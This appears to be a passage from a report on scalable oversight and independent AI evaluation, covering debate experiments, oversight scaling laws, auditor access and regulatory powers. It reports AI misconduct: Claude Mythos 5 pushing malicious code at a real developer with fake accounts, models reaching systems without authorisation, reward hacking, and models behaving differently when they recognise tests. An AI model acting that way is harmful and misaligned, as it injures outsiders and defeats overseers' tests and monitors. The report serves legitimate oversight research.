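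The amount of evidence depends on how likely a check is to expose a false claim and how reliably the person carries it out. If a schedule has 20 requirements and breaks only one, a random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. Other tests are more powerful. One way to check the product of two large tables of numbers, for example, is to multiply them by a random list of numbers, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues give these results if the AI system always responds adequately and the person accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time:

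| Chance that a correctly done check exposes a false claim | Checks the person does correctly | Passes needed to accept | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 5 | 99.5% |

With only 20 requirements, the organiser would do better to check each one once. The method is most useful when a few simple checks can each expose a large share of false claims. Even then, every extra check gives a tired or careless person another chance to reject a true claim. Many questions people ask AI systems have no known test of this kind, and the theory does not provide one. Whoever uses the method has to show that a check would expose a false claim often enough, however the system answers. A persuasive explanation is evidence only if the person can check something in it.

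### Winning a debate and learning to be right

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still affect the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater can often choose among several true statements that would all win. In their analysis of doubly-efficient debate, a debater slightly shifts its probability estimates to give the judge information about an unrelated question. Each shift can be too small to lose the debate, but the information can add up over many rounds. They propose checking for consistent shifts across several rounds, which limits this tactic but makes more work for the judge.

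In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues made a broader objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Debate is meant to be a way to train AI systems, but most of the theory covers only whether an honest debater has a winning strategy, which the system might never learn. They also think an AI system's main advantage over people is more likely to come from learning facts and patterns that people have not learned than from the ability to do enormous computations. In their view, learning should therefore be at the centre of the theory.

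In their model, an AI system answers a series of questions and learns only from the judge's verdicts, without seeing the correct answers or knowing in advance how the judge decides. In some cases, two debaters who try to defeat each other never learn to answer correctly, while two who cooperate do so after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a good reason not to assume that competition is always the best way to train. But cooperating debaters in this model both try to lead the judge to the truth, and a checker cannot assume that real systems will do so. Irving and colleagues had rejected the similar idea of rewarding both debaters when they seem honest, because the debaters might agree on the same lie.

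The 2018 paper also raised a concern about training. Two debaters might both become honest and, with no lies to expose, gradually forget how to expose them. If one then started lying again, it could beat the other. The paper expressed hope that methods from game-playing AI would prevent this, but reported no known proof.

Lechner and colleagues also studied judges who are sometimes wrong. They proved that, on some problems, a system can learn with d mistakes from a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, for example, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, 100 wrong labels need not cause many more than 100 mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may cause fewer mistakes in real tasks. But if a real task behaved like this, a judge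 who was wrong 1% of the time could train a system that was wrong much more often.

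## How well do weaker judges do in experiments as the gap grows?

Weaker judges usually do better after hearing two AI systems argue for opposing answers than after hearing one system argue for a single answer. But they often do no better than they would alone, unless the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Most experiments have tested fairly modest gaps in ability. Very few have tested debates in which one side is stronger than the other, though those debates would be the most relevant to equality of arms.

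### How researchers make a judge weak

Researchers need a judge who cannot reliably answer the questions alone, and they need to know the answers themselves so that they can mark the judge's verdicts. They can give the debaters a text and hide it from the judge, which creates a resource gap that handing over the text would close. They can also use a smaller AI model as the judge, which creates a capability gap.

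The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate, after consultancy (where one system argues for an answer and the judge questions it) and with no help. In most studies the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%. This makes consultancy easy for debate to beat, so comparing debate with no help is usually more informative.

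The first experiments used people as debaters, and short debates did not noticeably help judges answer questions about a story they had not read. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got good results with AI debaters, who could quote from the story using a tool that checked the quotations:

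| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, judges also did better with debate than with no help, but no better than when they were simply given the article. When nothing was hidden, they did little or no better with debate than with no help. Much of debate's benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from bringing out hidden evidence. This favours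 disclosing disputed secret material to the judge over having two experts argue about it, at least if the judge can understand it.

### Putting a number on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in skill into an expected win rate. An overseer rated G should beat an opponent rated H with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

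| Opponent's lead in rating | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Engels and colleagues rated how well each model played each side of four oversight games. They then fitted lines to show how skill at each game rose with general ability, as measured by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer.

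A lead of 400 points in general ability can therefore matter much more in some games than in others. Suppose the overseer and its opponent are evenly matched when their general ratings are equal, and the opponent's rating in the game rises by half a point for every point of general ability. An opponent 400 points ahead in general ability is then 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If general ability doesn't help the opponent in the game, the overseer wins half the time.

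Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. In the example, if the overseer's skill rose at the same rate as the opponent's, two stages of 200 points would each have a 36% chance of success but only a 13% chance of both succeeding, so a single stage would be better. Stages help more when the overseer has an advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

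These are the estimated success rates when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of stages:

| Game | Overseer's task | Whose skill rose faster with general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an opponent | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after hearing both sides | Overseer's (debaters' stayed flat) | 51.7% |
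| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden fault | Opponent's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a role-play | Overseer's (opponent's stayed mostly flat) | 9.4% |

A success rate of 51.7% in debate means that the judge has learned almost nothing from it, since a coin toss would score 50%. Random play would almost never win the other games, so debate's much higher score does not show that it is safer.

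The figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains of oversight from the fitted lines, without running the chains.

The flat line for debaters is encouraging because it suggests stronger debaters did not mislead judges more often. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout. The better judges may just have known more of the answers, without being better at assessing arguments. In real use, people would give stronger systems harder questions.

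### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid no information from the judge. One copy of a stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. They compared this setup with a consultancy, in which the first copy defended its own solution with no critic.

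The results use macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, so it cannot score well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
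| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

The two widest gaps came with large gains, so the size of the gap does not explain these results. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims rather than only summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges checked the work in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed from debates. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, and the successful ones also used the more capable models.

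Where the critic helped, its first statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues also doubled the computing power for consultancy by adding a second consultant, but it still did worse than debate. So an independent critic was more useful than a second consultant, but only to a judge who could check what the critic said.

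### Asking the experts to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had expert models cooperate instead of compete. Two experts that disagreed looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could change its answer over up to five turns. A weaker model then gave the final verdict. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one expert was right and the other wrong. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

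| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts advising separately | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better expert | 64.6% |

One of the two experts was right each time, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Judges who watched a debate did no better, although they did far better than judges working alone.

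In a further test with the first pair of experts, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments that weaker judges cannot follow.

But the judge did very little in the cooperative version. The experts agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Cooperation seems to help a weak judge mainly by letting the experts make the decision instead. If both experts settle on a wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honestly seeking the truth, which a court can't assume of a company defending its own product.

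### Human judges and what they already believe

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

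AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. When the researchers planted no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three small open models did worse after the debates, though only Gemma's decline was statistically significant. These results are a reason not to replace people with small AI judges when the gap is wide.

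Groups of judges did not fully solve the problem either. Weighting people's votes by their confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but letting people discuss the debate first did not raise it further. When a panel of three AI judges had to agree, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, even when their own was right.

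Seeing an AI system's answer can also distort a judge's view. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI model they consulted answered three of the four correctly. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Showing people arguments for both answers did not improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong.

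A second study gave 106 people much more time. They saw an AI model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by the model, but they scored 73%, against 74% for the others. Ten people who worked without any AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat everyone in the main study. That group is too small to show that working alone is better, but its results show that a plausible AI answer can add very little to careful research.

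The gang rape case PCAST described suggests that the same problem can arise with forensic evidence. A defence expert who starts with a likelihood ratio in the quintillions may look mainly for reasons to believe it. It would probably help if the expert examined the laboratory's data before seeing the ratio.

### When one debater is stronger

Debates between a strong side and a weak one, such as a well-funded laboratory and a defendant, would be the closest test of equality of arms, but researchers have run few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that much of the experimental research has used debaters that differ only in who speaks first. Khan and colleagues and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) both define judge accuracy as accuracy in debates between identical copies of a model.

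Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between unequal debaters, with 20 entrants based on four models. Some entrants used extra computing power to write several versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive. The choice of model affected success more than the extra computing power did. Debaters also did better when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. But the tournament was meant to rank the debaters, and the researchers measured the judge's accuracy separately, in debates between equals.

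The advantage of arguing for the truth may not make up for being less persuasive. Suppose that advantage is worth 50 rating points, but the opponent is 150 points more persuasive. The honest side is then 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on the task and the judge.

The cooperative experiment by Jiang and colleagues hints at what happens between unequal experts. In the first pair, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on about 64% of the disputed questions and GPT-4o on about 36%. When GPT-4o had the right answer, it switched to the wrong one about six times as often as it kept the right one. Claude kept its right answers slightly more often than it dropped them. GPT-4o also gave up most of its wrong answers, so it may just have changed its answers readily. Even so, a process that rewards agreement can lose the weaker side's correct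 objections.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) also set different models against each other in 60 debates. Its AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, and the researchers chose not to rely on the verdicts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model increasingly learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers.

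In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words. Like a court's limit on speaking time, this has the drawback that a sound objection may need more space. When they made the judge weaker still, adding a round in which the solver could reply compensated for the change. Rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but those tested only single verdicts, and replies may matter more when a model is learning from thousands of verdicts.

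### From known answers to real disputes

These experiments need questions with known answers, so they are more clear-cut than most real disputes. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one expert was right. In a dispute over DNA software, both experts may be wrong, or they may disagree about which question to ask. If they disagree about the size of a likelihood ratio, there is no true value to score the judge against.

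The debaters in the hidden-text experiments also had equal access to the evidence, and the judge could trust that their quotations were genuine. Wakefield's lawyers could not read the code that Cybergenetics relied on. The good results with hidden texts therefore show how well an uninformed judge can do when both sides are equally informed, and are probably too optimistic for a case in which only one side has seen the material.

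Real judges have an advantage over those in most of the experiments because they don't always have to choose the more likely answer. A criminal court that is unsure must acquit. When Carro and colleagues counted only the people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just over a quarter of the verdicts met it. A demanding standard of proof can therefore protect a defendant from some of the judge's mistakes, but about one in four of the most confident verdicts was still wrong.

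Researchers could test unequal contests more directly with DNA mixtures from known contributors. They could give one expert the program, its code and plenty of computing time, and give the other only the final report. A judge would decide whether a particular person had contributed to the mixture. The researchers could then give the weaker expert one extra resource at a time, such as a working copy of the program, and measure how much each one improved the verdicts.

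## What access do outside evaluators of AI models need, and what do they get?

An outside evaluator who can only send questions to an AI model can show that the model is capable of something dangerous, but usually cannot rule out a dangerous capability or show that the model will behave well when nobody is testing it. For that, evaluators need to see the model's reasoning, its internals and the developer's records. Some developers gave outsiders much of this access by agreement in 2026, but they usually kept some control over what the evaluators could publish.

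### From questions to company records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than question a model. As far as the public knew, outside audits of private models had until then relied mainly on such black-box testing. The paper compared this with white-box access and with what it called outside-the-box access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

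The table below follows their comparison but lists fine-tuning (further training on new examples) separately, because a developer can allow it without handing over the weights. It also adds the written reasoning that many models now produce before they answer.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | That the model can do a task, or misbehaves on particular inputs | What it does on inputs nobody tried, and why |
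| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out abilities that the model does not normally show | Whether some other training would bring out more |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model openly plans to cheat, underperform or exceed its instructions | Whether the written reasoning reflects what really drives its behaviour |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether more powerful searches find failures, and some of what the model has learned | The complete mechanism behind a behaviour |
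| Training records, incident logs and staff | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what has gone wrong before | Anything the developer did not record, notice or hand over |

Suppose a model writes sabotaged code only when a request contains three particular words in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion such sequences, and an evaluator who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Someone with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and search in the most promising directions. The search can still fail, but Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks, which use this kind of access, find unusual failures more reliably and with less effort.

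Evaluators who can only ask a system questions also cannot test its parts separately. If a company puts a filter in front of its model, an outsider may not know whether the filter or the model refused a request. This matters because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

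Black-box access lets evaluators test the actual system by questioning it, which they cannot do with only a description of its training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit. It does not settle when evaluators need more, and notes that stronger access carries greater risks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with several of these levels. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A checklist takes little work for either side, but the evaluator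 has to trust the answers.

Incident logs can reveal problems that no planned test would. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

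So the outside investigation had improved the company's account before METR reported anything. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who were free to share confidential information.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can also check a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. The section argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more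 often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

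METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

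This kind of reassurance weakens with each more capable model. It also reflects what outsiders are best placed to check. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model's abilities by giving it tasks, but needs much deeper access to judge the model's alignment or the company's monitoring.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot examine the examples, so they have to take METR's word for it. NIST's reviewers declined a private look at laboratories' DNA data to avoid putting their readers in that position. If METR had not seen the internal version, though, readers would have heard nothing about the problem.

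METR had found faults in Anthropic's evidence before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign of such automation. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the report's evidence. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The mistake was small, but METR thought the survey's small sample was one reason its results were weak evidence about the overall risk.

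### Access like an employee's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, an aim close to the definition of equality of arms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

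On 5 November, METR published its first results from a high-access assessment of Anthropic. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the private report and extensive other data. They agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

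The public can check little of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Adams can say less than that about what he saw in STRmix's code, but outsiders still get METR's well-informed opinion without the evidence for it. The less thorough review in October had needed no redactions.

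### When a model can recognise a test

A DNA program processes a validation sample in the same way as a sample from a crime scene, but a language model may behave differently when a situation looks artificial. In an account of its work on alignment, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that finding out whether a model will misbehave is a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

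This can distort results in either direction. A test may overstate the danger if the model thinks the people in a scenario are simulated and does things to them that it would not do to real people. It may understate the danger if the model suspects someone is checking its conduct and behaves better than usual. AISI encountered both problems when it investigated an incident in its own testing.

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the conditions "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project, created fake accounts to press for the code's approval, and tried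 to manipulate other AI coding assistants.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the malicious code was never accepted, that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

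Mythos 5 had described the developer as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out for AISI whether this was an honest mistake. They started from the summary of its work that the model had to rely on just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue with a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it directly what it was doing.

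After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so an evaluator who had only asked for its opinion would have been wrongly reassured. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI system was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid reasons always favoured continuing the attack. They called this a form of motivated reasoning and suspected that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was bad. They could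 not test this properly because they lacked detailed information about the training.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises that offered a similar temptation:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
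| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column, which comes from the models' written reasoning, changes how to interpret the scores. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack and held back mainly because of practical obstacles it identified, so it might well attack where that is easier. Even if 300 independent runs produce no attacks, the true rate in such situations could still be as high as about 1%.

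Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether training had improved the newer models or whether the models had recognised what AISI was testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Anthropic knows how it trained the models and AISI does not, so at least part of the disagreement comes from a resource gap. Training records might not settle it, but they would show whether Anthropic had made any change that could plausibly explain the improvement.

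GPT-6 Astra's score of 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly described its tool results as fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this about a real person, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its models' real work inside the company. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore still good evidence of a problem, but good behaviour counts for less as models get better at recognising tests.

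Visible reasoning was essential to the investigation, but the investigators had no way to verify its accuracy. Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The investigators cite Anthropic's finding that the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of its own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

### What regulators can demand

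METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares its workplace with some of them. It nonetheless showed in its October review that it is willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though those supervisors do not need the bank's permission.

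The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates powers of that kind. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to supply its documentation and any other information needed to check that the developer is following the law. If that is not enough, or if the Commission's AI Office wants to investigate a serious large-scale risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights or training records, so a developer might dispute whether it covers them. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

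The Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2026, and it has begun with the milder power, asking for information. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. With written answers, the office would be judging a developer's own account, much as METR did in its October review. Unlike METR, however, the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers.

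American law has offered less access. A 2023 executive order required developers of certain powerful models to share their test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on advanced AI, as passed later that year, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not give the state a right to test their models.

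### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about security. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and every additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Outside testing can also go wrong in other ways. AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the July incident. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, where a setup mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

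These are strong arguments for controlling how evaluators work, but much weaker ones for limiting them to asking the model questions. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms, legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries, and an interface that lets evaluators run any analysis they like on the weights but prevents them from copying anything. METR's team in Anthropic's offices is a version of this approach. Supervision can put evaluators at a disadvantage, because a company that can watch what they look at may learn what they suspect. The constant video recording that Cybergenetics wanted in Pickett's case would have posed the same risk.

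Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic says that some of the information evaluators need could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing its inputs and outputs. Perlin said much the same about TrueAllele. This argument against source code access is stronger for AI models, because most of what they do depends on their weights and not on code that a person wrote. But for the same reason, it does not show that evaluators can do without the weights, the reasoning or the training records.

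Evaluators can examine confidential evidence and keep it secret by publishing only their conclusions. Four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted this arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside those companies. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models with access to their reasoning, wrote a private report for each company, and let the companies approve which non-public information it could release.

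The public then has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence and competence matter much more. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. If a second evaluator repeats a test and gets the same result, readers don't have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

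The objection that access costs too much is weakest for material the developer already has. Anthropic had written its internal risk report before METR reviewed it, so sharing it cost little, and the withheld examples alone were enough to change METR's view of the monitoring. Giving evaluators desks, staff time and computing power for months is much more expensive, and a small developer might struggle to provide them. That expense is a reason to start with existing reports and logs, and to demand deeper access where those raise doubts or the model is especially capable.

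## What does checking cost, and does cheaper AI narrow the gap?

Cheaper AI helps a checker most when the cost of getting started would otherwise prevent the checker from contesting a system at all. That cost can be high, because showing that errors are rare takes a great many tests. If both sides are already spending money and can buy the same tools, lower prices change little about either side's chances.

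### The cost of ruling out rare errors

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The probability of n correct answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If a checker sees no errors in n tests, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

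| Error rate to rule out | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) | About 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Perlin reported the 0.005% rate for TrueAllele in *Anderson*. A single error during testing would raise the number of tests required from about 60,000 to about 95,000.

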